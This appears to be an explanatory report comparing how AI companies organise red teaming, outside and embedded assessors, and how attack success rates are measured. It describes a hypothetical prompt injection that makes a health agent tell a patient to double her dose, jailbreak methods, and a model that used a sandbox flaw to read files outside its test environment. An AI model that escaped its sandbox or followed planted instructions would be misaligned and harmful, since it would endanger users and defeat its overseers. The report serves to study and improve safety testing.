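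Misalignment is mainly the concern of Anthropic's alignment researchers. One of their teams, Alignment Stress-Testing, tries to prove that the company's plans for keeping its models safe won't work. In *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team says it won't run the company's required evaluations itself. It challenges the reasoning behind the plans, so it is much like the devil's advocates whom the Defense Science Board counted as red teams. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader introduces its work through the internal review required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk.

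Anthropic has long divided testing by subject. Its older post *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* treats tests of the company's usage policies, tests for national-security threats, and tests in different languages and cultures as separate methods.

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 has separate chapters on cyber capabilities, harmful requests, agents and alignment. The headings don't show which teams ran the tests, but they do show how hard it is to sort failures by subject. During outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its test environment. A security engineer would call this a break-in, but Anthropic discusses it in the alignment chapter, presumably because the model itself did it. The chapter on agents covers both prompt injection and the use of agents to run political influence campaigns.

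### What OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA and Amazon have published

OpenAI's arrangements are in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company shut its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and gave subjects such as biology and cyber to senior staff in existing teams. A spokesperson told TNW that OpenAI had not disbanded the team, and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. In both accounts, each subject has its own leader. They differ on whether a single team still brings the subjects together, as Preparedness did when OpenAI advertised a job there, *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming*. At that time, the team linked evaluations, internal red teaming and safeguards.

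At least one red-team job at OpenAI is in another department, Intelligence and Investigations, which detects and stops abuse of the company's products, according to the 2026 job advertisement *Red Team Specialist*. The specialist tests how much the models could help real hackers and whether the safeguards stop them. They also spend some time on hijacked agents, and turn findings into advice for colleagues in security, research, product, policy and engineering. Applicants need depth in either cybersecurity or model evaluation, plus a working knowledge of the other. Separate teams rely on people who know both fields, because a team can't use another team's findings if none of its members understand them.

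OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and protection for users under 18. The company mentions internal, external, human and automated testing, but does not name a team responsible for any of it.

Two groups at Meta, the "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" at Meta Superintelligence Labs and the AI Security Team, signed both the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) in April and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) in July. The author lists don't establish whether the first group tested for harm and the second for security. The July report covers harmful requests and prompt injection in a single chapter, and either group could have done any of the tests in it.

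NVIDIA has a large language model (LLM) red team and an AI red team. Both check its models and infrastructure for vulnerabilities and unwanted behaviour, and the company postpones a release if a model does badly. NVIDIA doesn't explain how their duties differ, but it defines two kinds of red teaming. Security red teaming covers attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a model or the system around it, and judging the results usually requires a security background. Content-based red teaming tests whether someone can manipulate a model into producing offensive, unsafe or otherwise unwanted output, and it usually requires help from ethicists, lawyers or other experts.

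In a 2023 introduction to its AI red team, NVIDIA accepted that different teams could handle different parts of an assessment. Existing security testers could look for technical flaws, machine-learning researchers for weaknesses in the model, and responsible-AI staff for harm and abuse. But NVIDIA preferred to keep these skills in the same team or adjacent ones. It had seen security testers contribute to academic papers, and data scientists receive credit for entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. By late 2025 the posts on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page were mostly about security, such as attacks on AI coding tools, though they may not reflect everything the team tests.

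At Amazon, a team's name is a poor guide to what it tests. The Amazon Nova Responsible AI group produced the evaluation of the Nova Premier model by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), which covers offensive hacking as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. At Microsoft, "responsible AI" usually means work other than security. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* provides for in-house experts and outside firms to test models for safety and security, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission adds privacy, fairness and truthfulness. Neither document makes clear whether the in-house experts form one team or several. The Responsible AI group also worked with Chatterbox Labs, part of the software company Red Hat, to improve the safety and security of Amazon's Nova 2 models. In *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues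 explain that they tested early versions repeatedly, whereas outside testers often see only a nearly finished model.

Google and Anthropic clearly divide the work among specialists, and OpenAI divides at least some of it by subject. Meta's and Amazon's publications are consistent with either a joint team or separate ones. NVIDIA has two teams but hasn't publicly distinguished their duties, and it said it preferred to keep them close together. None of this shows which arrangement finds more failures, so the case for separation rests mostly on argument.

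### Why keep the specialists apart

The best argument for separate teams is depth of skill. In one of Anthropic's security tests, an automated attacker can call a protected model up to 400 times to try to get help with tasks such as encrypting a victim's files with a key that only the attacker holds. A program then checks whether the attack worked. Whoever designs this test has to know how ransomware works and how an attacker might fool the check.

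Another of Anthropic's tests covers illegal drugs. In one scenario, the model refused to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many such replies, including some that discouraged drug use. Someone who knows addiction medicine should judge whether such a reply saves lives or helps a person take drugs, because expertise in ransomware doesn't help answer that question.

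A joint team can hire one of each, as Microsoft has done, but a lone clinician among 20 hackers has no colleague who can challenge a mistaken judgement, and may struggle to win an argument about what to test next. Specialists in the same field can train each other and keep up with the latest cases, and are less likely to misread their results. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that an increase in harmful outputs may only mean that a company has tested more widely or become better at detection. A manager with no experience of child-safety work could easily take the increase as proof that the product had become more dangerous.

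Testers also need different habits for different adversaries. Google's AI Red Team may have to think like a foreign intelligence service that has months to work and wants to stay hidden. Someone who wants abusive images can use an ordinary account and has no reason to enter Google's network. A teenager who asks about dieting isn't an adversary. A tester who imitates spies for most of the year may start to think the simple failures these users encounter aren't worth attention.

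Disclosure is another reason to keep the work apart. Security researchers normally follow coordinated disclosure, and NVIDIA reports that this is common for language models too. Evidence of a harmful output is harder to share. If the output is a recipe for a toxin, the evidence is itself dangerous, and fixing one company's model does not fix another that gives the same answer. In September 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published work on how well vulnerability disclosure methods suit AI model safeguards. A small specialist team makes it easier to control who sees dangerous outputs. However, a joint team could have two disclosure procedures and restrict some files to a few members, so this is a stronger argument for separate rules than for separate teams.

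Specialist teams can also make ownership clearer. If a child-safety team exists and a product produces abusive images, everyone knows whom to ask. TNW, discussing OpenAI, adds that specialists who work beside the engineers may get a faster response than a central department whose warnings people file and then ignore. But TNW also notes that under the old structure a named team was responsible for judging catastrophic risk as a whole, and outsiders could hold it to account. Dividing the work by subject can leave no one responsible for the product as a whole.

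### When a failure crosses both areas

Suppose a health company offers an agent that reads web pages for patients and sends them reminders. Someone hides an instruction on a page about blood-pressure tablets, telling any AI system to recommend a double dose. A patient asks the agent to check when she should take her tablets. The agent reads the page, follows the hidden instruction and sends her a reminder to take two at once.

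A security team would test this agent by hiding instructions in web pages, and would probably try to make it reveal patients' records or send messages to strangers. The false reminder involves neither, since it goes to the right patient and no data leaves the system. A harm team would ask the agent about doses, perhaps in the role of a confused patient. Its test pages contain no hidden instructions, so the agent would answer sensibly, and both teams could report that they had found nothing wrong.

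NVIDIA's definitions show how this can happen. Its security testers handle prompt injection that violates a security property, and the false reminder arguably violates integrity because an outsider has changed what the agent sends. Its content testers handle unsafe output that results from manipulation, and the reminder fits that description equally well. Each team could therefore reasonably leave the failure to the other.

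A failure like Air Canada's could fall outside both categories. NVIDIA includes promises on the owner's behalf among the outputs that content testers look for, but its definition covers behaviour under adversarial manipulation. The bereaved customer didn't manipulate anything. Google's Content Adversarial Red Team also concentrates on malicious users. A company with this kind of team needs other tests for innocent questions. Google runs large-scale evaluations against its content policies, which cover subjects such as medical information, and Anthropic tests how its models respond to users who may be at risk of suicide or have an eating disorder.

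The gap can also lie between companies. Meta tested how well Muse Spark 1.1 resists prompt injection without the defences a finished product would have. It recommends that businesses building on the model add their own defences, such as a strict list of the tools an agent may use. If the health company used this model, it might assume that Meta had already tested for false reminders, while Meta would expect the health company to test its own product.

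Supporters of separate teams can answer that specialists from different departments can still run a test together. Google's AI and conventional red teams already do this. For the health agent, a security tester could write the hidden line and a pharmacist could choose a dangerous dose that looks plausible. One named manager would be responsible for the finding until the product team fixed the fault. OpenAI describes a similar mixed group at UK AISI, in which specialists in AI red teaming and in biosecurity tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them its internal policy guidance and switched off some protections so they could test others individually.

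Separate teams still need someone to recognise when a product needs a mixed exercise. That person must see both test plans before the work starts and have the authority to add the missing case.

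## The case for spreading tests across product teams and outside testers

The argument for spreading tests is that builders, users and specialists each know part of what testers need to know, so each should do part of the testing. People can add a case to a test plan only if they know it could happen. The engineers who let the health agent read web pages know which sites it visits. A pharmacist knows which wrong doses look plausible, and a carer may know that people often ask about tablets on a parent's behalf. No central red team employs all of these people, whether or not it tests for security flaws and harmful behaviour separately.

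### Testing from first design to retirement

Majumdar and colleagues criticise many AI companies for testing only what they have already built. By that time a company has made choices that testers can't easily reverse, such as letting a chatbot issue refunds. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to begin at a product's inception, when someone should ask whether the product needs AI and what it must never do. Testing would continue through design, data collection, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

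At the design stage, testers would ask whether passengers might trust the airline's assistant too much and how staff will notice its mistakes. When the airline collects data, they would ask which passengers the data leaves out and whether an attacker could slip in false examples. During development they would check the code the airline takes from other companies, and at deployment they would find out what passengers see if an update fails halfway. Retiring the assistant also carries risks, because private conversations may survive in backups and passengers may not know where to go for help.

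Product teams have their clearest advantage during maintenance. A central team that tested the assistant in January may not know that the airline changed its bereavement policy in March, but the staff who loaded the new policy can test the assistant on it the same afternoon. Majumdar and colleagues warn that organisations often change a system without testing for every kind of failure the change could cause.

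They want mixed groups of lawyers, ethicists, managers and technical staff to do this work, not product teams alone. But a central red team can't attend seven stages of every product in a large company, so people already working on each product have to do much of it.

Because those people lack a red team's independence, they need help and someone to check their work. Microsoft's RAMPART tool lets a product team rerun attacks that none of its members would have thought of, and central reviewers look at products before release. But rerunning old attacks won't reveal a new kind of failure, and the reviews can't all be deep. Reviewers handled nearly 2,500 in a year, or about ten every working day, so they presumably rely heavily on what each product team tells them, and a team that never thought of bereaved customers won't mention them. The central red team therefore still has to look for new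 failures, and it would be sensible to have it test a few ordinary products at random as well as the important ones.

Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework without trying it out, so they can't show that testing at seven stages finds more failures than one thorough test before launch. They accept that departments would have to work together in new ways. Testers would also need better software to track a weakness from one part of a system to another.

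### What specialists do under contract

Product teams and the central red team share an employer and probably many of its assumptions, which outside testers may not hold. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own announcement, reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. CAISI's trial attack got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The case shows that a rich company with its own testers can miss a serious flaw. It doesn't show how often outsiders find flaws, because OpenAI chose to publicise this success.

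OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three jobs the company gives to outside specialists. One is independent evaluation, in which a group applies its own methods to a question such as how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI may provide early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, or the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Testers can search that text for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming.

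In a methodology review, outsiders check an experiment OpenAI has run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in order to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat this, so reviewers spent several weeks examining the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed its final procedure in response to some of their advice and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

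The third job is expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave subject-matter experts a model that refuses nothing and asked them to work through biological scenarios they wrote themselves. The experts then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the experts measure what the model can do rather than attack its safeguards. Using the experts' scenarios meant the exercise didn't depend entirely on OpenAI's ideas, although OpenAI had already chosen the subject.

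OpenAI offers all these assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results. The company has more control over publication. In excerpts from its contracts, testers must get written approval before they publish, and they must keep the contract terms and anything an unreleased model produces confidential. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and several groups have published their findings after a review. But nothing in the excerpts prevents OpenAI from withholding approval because it dislikes a finding.

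### University groups, contests and public events

Microsoft uses its External Red Team Alliance to recruit outsiders in two different ways. The first is unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 for continuing research on language models, including the longer-term effects of highly capable ones. Microsoft doesn't ask for particular results or tie the research to its products, so the laboratories choose the questions and don't have to test anything Microsoft sells. A gift of this size would pay for perhaps a few months of one researcher's time, and Microsoft can't count on it to find faults in a product that is about to be released.

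The second part of the Alliance is a network of specialists, including experts in a particular kind of attack, language or region, who can join Microsoft's own red-team exercises. Here Microsoft decides when it needs help, and the specialists work on a real system. They could help settle the question the Phi-3.5 tests left open about languages with little training text.

A contest recruits people nobody would have known to hire. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the best performer in the start-up's original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. Gray Swan launched a new version in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and sponsorship from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Its participants use prompt injection to hijack agents.

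Contestants choose their own attacks, but the organisers build the scenarios, so a contest about prompt injection won't reward someone who finds that an assistant gives bad advice to a grieving customer. The public Arena uses models with their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with unguarded models, where it vets the participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements. All the tests take place in simulated environments because agents might do real damage. Contestants must direct their own agents, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores their agent's misbehaviour.

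A bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, lets outsiders choose more freely what to look for. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has opened a public channel for reporting safety failures and misuse, separate from the usual one for software flaws. This gives bounty hunters somewhere to report a dangerous answer they find by accident.

Public exercises such as the one at DEF CON in 2023 can bring in thousands of people who don't work in AI. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners in 26 sessions and observed three public events. They found that organisers let the public evaluate systems that companies had already built, but gave them no direct say in systems still under development. For example, a participant can show that the airline's assistant misleads bereaved customers, but can't question the airline's decision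 to use an assistant to handle refunds.

Singh and colleagues ask whether such events protect the public or merely use it as a resource. They would like companies to start from people's everyday experiences of harm, early in development. They also value the events as public education, because participants learn how models fail. That education is worthwhile, but it doesn't give a company a thorough test of its product.

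### Assessors who work inside the company

Most of these outsiders see a model only when it is finished or nearly finished. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that this is too late. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models happened during development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on how a company supervises its models, which outsiders can't learn by sending prompts. An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months, with access to at least some of its internal models, records and staff.

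Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but it can show the evidence to evaluators, who then tell the public what they conclude. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

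METR published its first major results under this arrangement in November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is a different question from whether a product leaks data or harms a customer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

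Anthropic used its right to redact on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a statement that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. When a committee of British MPs asked for the missing material, Anthropic refused. White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the information could help other developers move faster, but she accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

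OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two months later, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than his promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access won't be comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally.

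Transluce did negotiate some protection. It can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and explain how the refusals affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which six people will carry out over four months. This improves on the contract excerpts of 2025, in which the terms themselves were confidential.

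Conversations with employees are the most awkward part. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms: if an engineer tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

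Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has chosen credible assessors for useful investigations but still hasn't kept Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. OpenAI's first assessments are also limited because they concentrate on models during training and internal use, so they won't show whether a finished product reveals a stranger's booking or gives dangerous advice to someone in distress.

The table compares the five arrangements, using OpenAI's terms for contracted and embedded assessors, Microsoft's for universities and Gray Swan's for contests.

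| Testers | Who chooses the questions | Access | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted specialists | OpenAI picks the subject; specialists often pick the method | Early models, sometimes with fewer safeguards | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | The tester, with OpenAI's written approval |
| University groups | The laboratory | Microsoft announced money, not special access | Microsoft, by unrestricted gift | The laboratory, with no set results to deliver |
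| Prize contests | Organisers set the goals; contestants invent the attacks | Guarded models in a simulated setting | Sponsoring AI companies | Private contests require non-disclosure agreements |
| Public exercises | Organisers set the tasks; participants write the prompts | Systems that companies have already built | Varies; many participants are volunteers | Varies by event |
| Embedded assessors | OpenAI and the assessor agree a scope | Selected internal models, records and sometimes staff | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing | The assessor, after redactions |

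Testers with the most freedom to choose their questions tend to have the least access. A university laboratory can study whatever it likes but may never see an unreleased model, while an embedded assessor can see one but can't publish the results. An organisation that wants both freedom and access will need more than one kind of outside tester.

### Secrecy, cost and skill

A company that gives outside testers access also gives thieves another place to look for its secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. This risk is a reason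 to match access to the task. A contestant doesn't need a model without safeguards to test a finished product, and an embedded assessor can work on the company's own computers, as Transluce will.

Too much secrecy is also a problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would undermine human control. In a mature field, readers might accept an expert's verdict without seeing the data. Here, two competent assessors could reasonably read the same evidence differently, so Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence. METR's list of redactions shows readers how much is missing, but not whether METR judged it correctly. A second assessor with the same access could check that judgement. Time limits on confidentiality may also help. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts ends most confidentiality after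 two years, except for trade secrets, although by then most people will have moved on to another model.

The costs vary enormously. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work well beyond embedded assessments. A single assessment can take modest labour, since two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year's work for one person, not counting the time Anthropic's staff spent answering questions. An airline with a chatbot needs nothing on this scale. It could pay a bereavement counsellor for a few days to write realistic questions, and a security firm to attack the refund system. Both would probably tell it more about its product than an expert on runaway AI could.

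Outsiders' skills vary, and job titles are a poor guide to them, as the lawyer from Melbourne shows. The skills testers need are also changing. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical knowledge than attacking chatbots, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has about 15,000 members, but Gray Swan has had to work to keep them involved. It now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to join paid tests of real systems. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

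A contest can find people who are good at getting past a model's safeguards, but it is a poor way to find people with clinical knowledge, which the scoring doesn't reward. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most employees who do red teaming also have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics. This uneven skill is a reason to choose testers according to the question, wherever they work.

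However, results from many testers are hard to combine. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face warns that inconsistent methods make evaluations difficult to compare, according to EconoTimes. Spreading the tests therefore increases the need for a central team to read all the reports and judge them by one standard.

### Can a company choose its own examiner?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR is also small. Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

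METR has at least disagreed publicly with its host, Anthropic, which had judged that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is evidence of independent judgement, though the disagreement didn't require Anthropic to withdraw a product. Refusing payment also helps, as does Transluce's right to take a dispute to OpenAI's board committee. Commercial pressure can take other forms. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

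Only a government can give an assessor the right to stay if the company wants it to leave, so none of these safeguards provides it. Anthropic has set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding and independence. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, goes further and proposes testing by the company, by qualified outsiders, and by government for the most serious risks. Outside scrutiny would increase with the danger, and developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them to government tests before release. Governments could borrow methods from industry but would keep the authority to set requirements and make the important decisions.

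Government testers also have knowledge that companies can't hire. Microsoft explains in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that tests for national-security risks depend on expertise found only in bodies such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, and in the agencies they work with. A company can't easily judge whether a model's advice on nuclear materials is accurate if the correct answer is a state secret. Microsoft's agreement with the British institute also covers research on how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations.

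Even with compulsory testing, the makers of most products would still be responsible for testing them. Microsoft's proposal applies to frontier models before release. An airline that builds its assistant on one of these models would add its own refund policy, customer records and payment system afterwards, and would have to find its own testers for those.

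## Whether security flaws and harmful outputs can be measured the same way

Microsoft's single severity scale for security vulnerabilities and harmful content is one of the main benefits of its joint team, but only if a rating means roughly the same thing for both. If nobody can say whether a leaked file is worse than a biased picture, the team has no good way to rank the two kinds of problem together. It would still benefit from sharing techniques and from noticing when a fix for one problem worsens another.

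### An outdated component and a biased image generator

In one operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for conventional flaws in an application that uses generative AI to process video. They scanned the services behind it and found an old version of FFmpeg, a free program that many products use to read and convert video. They wrote a malicious m3u8 file, a playlist that tells software where to fetch each part of a video, then sent it to the service and watched for a reply containing details of internal resources. They were testing for server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an outsider make requests through a server, which can often reach places the outsider can't.

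In another operation, the team tested whether an image generator reproduced stereotypes about men and women. The testers wrote prompts that described people without mentioning gender, such as a standing secretary talking to a seated boss in a conference room. They submitted each prompt 50 times and recorded by hand the gender of the people in the pictures.

Anyone with the same file and the same version of FFmpeg should be able to reproduce the video flaw. The bias lies in the proportions across many pictures, because a male boss with a female secretary is unobjectionable in any single one. Bullwinkel and colleagues published four of the pictures but no counts. If, for example, 40 of the 50 bosses were men, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), and a second tester might well count 36 or 44.

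The two findings also differ in how well their causes are understood. Server-side request forgery has an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and engineers can trace it to a particular component. For the image generator, the team recorded the weakness as "model bias", which only restates the finding. The cause might be the training pictures, their captions or some later adjustment. Without knowing which, testers can't predict what other prompts will produce the same imbalance.

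Bullwinkel and colleagues think conventional security flaws are usually straightforward to rate for severity, though they published no rating for either the video flaw or the image generator. For the video flaw, a rater would ask what an attacker could reach and how easily. For the image generator, the rater would first have to decide what proportion of the bosses pictured should be women. It could be half, or it could match the share of women among real bosses in a country the rater would also have to choose. Each choice is defensible, and each would give the same 50 pictures a different score.

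The owners of the video service fixed it by updating FFmpeg and moving it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation also limits the damage from other flaws in FFmpeg, including undiscovered ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no repair for the image generator. Its developers could retrain it or instruct it to vary the gender of the people it draws, but they would have to check that it could still draw particular historical events correctly.

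This contrast is extreme because the video flaw had little to do with AI. Attacks on models fall in between. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a company can usually block a jailbreak once it learns of it. But blocking one jailbreak doesn't remove the weakness that allowed it, and researchers keep finding new jailbreaks.

### Failures that happen by chance

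Because a language model's replies vary, a tester can easily miss a rare fault. If each try independently has a probability p of triggering the fault, the chance that n tries all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of tries, a tester has only about a 39 per cent chance of seeing it in 50 tries and needs 299 tries for a 95 per cent chance. A tester who sees no failures in 50 tries can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 6 per cent. Fifty pictures per prompt are therefore enough to detect a strong imbalance between men and women, but would probably miss a degrading picture that the generator produces once in a hundred requests.

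Attacks on the security of AI systems depend on chance too. The attack that the US government's testers devised against ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. But some harms are perfectly repeatable. If the airline's assistant retrieves an out-of-date refund policy, it may mislead every customer who asks. Reproducibility therefore differs mostly between models and conventional software, rather than between security flaws and harmful outputs.

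Security engineers can limit the damage from an attack without measuring how often it succeeds, an option that harm testers often lack. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model which reads untrusted material may produce any output and may reveal any private information it was given. A designer who assumes this can require a person's approval before an assistant pays a refund, without knowing whether a prompt injection works 2 per cent of the time or 50. The owners of a medical chatbot can't protect its users by forbidding it to give advice, so they need to know how often the advice is dangerous.

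The same reduction in failure rate can also be a large improvement for harm testing but a small one for security, because an attacker can repeat a prompt until it works, whereas a person in distress may ask once and act on the answer. Suppose developers reduce a failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Among a million people who each ask once, the number who get a bad answer falls from 10,000 to 1,000. An attacker who wants a 95 per cent chance of success now needs about 3,000 attempts instead of 299, which is little extra trouble if software makes the attempts.

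### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that a lower rate often doesn't show that a product is safer, although readers naturally take it that way. They say a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one would fail the first condition, and they find that AI researchers make the equivalent mistake.

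Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreaks. The first method adds a string of characters to a prompt and refines it by algorithm over 500 steps. The researchers generated one reply to each finished prompt, and the method succeeded on 31 per cent of the harmful requests. The second leaves the prompt unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and reported success on 89 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with only a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The gap between 31 and 89 per cent may therefore come largely from the number of tries.

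The table shows how much the counting rule matters if attempts are independent.

| Chance per attempt | Any success in 50 | Any success in 100 | Any success in 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 98% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A company could thus report a success rate of either 2 per cent or 87 per cent for the same weakness, and both would be correct.

To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 2 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, without any jailbreak. They collected 50 replies to each request, using a setting that made the model's word choice very random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 per cent on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60. The two studies used different judges,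 so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but some apparently sophisticated attacks may work no better than repeating the request. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but more attempts would also give a current model more chances to produce a harmful reply.

Two models with the same average failure rate can also differ greatly under repeated attempts. Suppose both fail on 1 per cent of single attempts, averaged over 100 requests, but one always fails on the same request and never on the other 99, while the other has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each request. After 100 tries at each request, the first model has failed on only one of them and the second on about 63. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. Making its word choices more random barely changed the average failure rate for single attempts over most of the range of settings, but it gave more requests a small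 chance of causing a failure, which repeated attempts could exploit.

One remedy is to state the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines its measure for chemical-weapons requests as the "chance of a break within one attempt". In November 2026 it gave 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The two figures can be compared, but a reader can't use them to calculate how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed, because some attacks may work almost every time and others never.

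The requests can also be unsuitable. The 160 in the earlier study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can reasonably answer. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's rules. They found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of these requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. A high success rate on such questions may show only that the model is helpful. Errors by judge models can distort the rates further.

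For a joint team, the most important warning is against comparing scores across different types of risk. Chouldechova and colleagues liken easy questions about adult content and hard ones about hate speech to a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Different scores don't show which subject the student knows better. In the invented example of the email assistant, the scammer's link appeared in 9 of 50 summaries and the clinic's instruction was missing from 3 of 50. This doesn't mean that the link is three times as serious, or even that it will affect more people.

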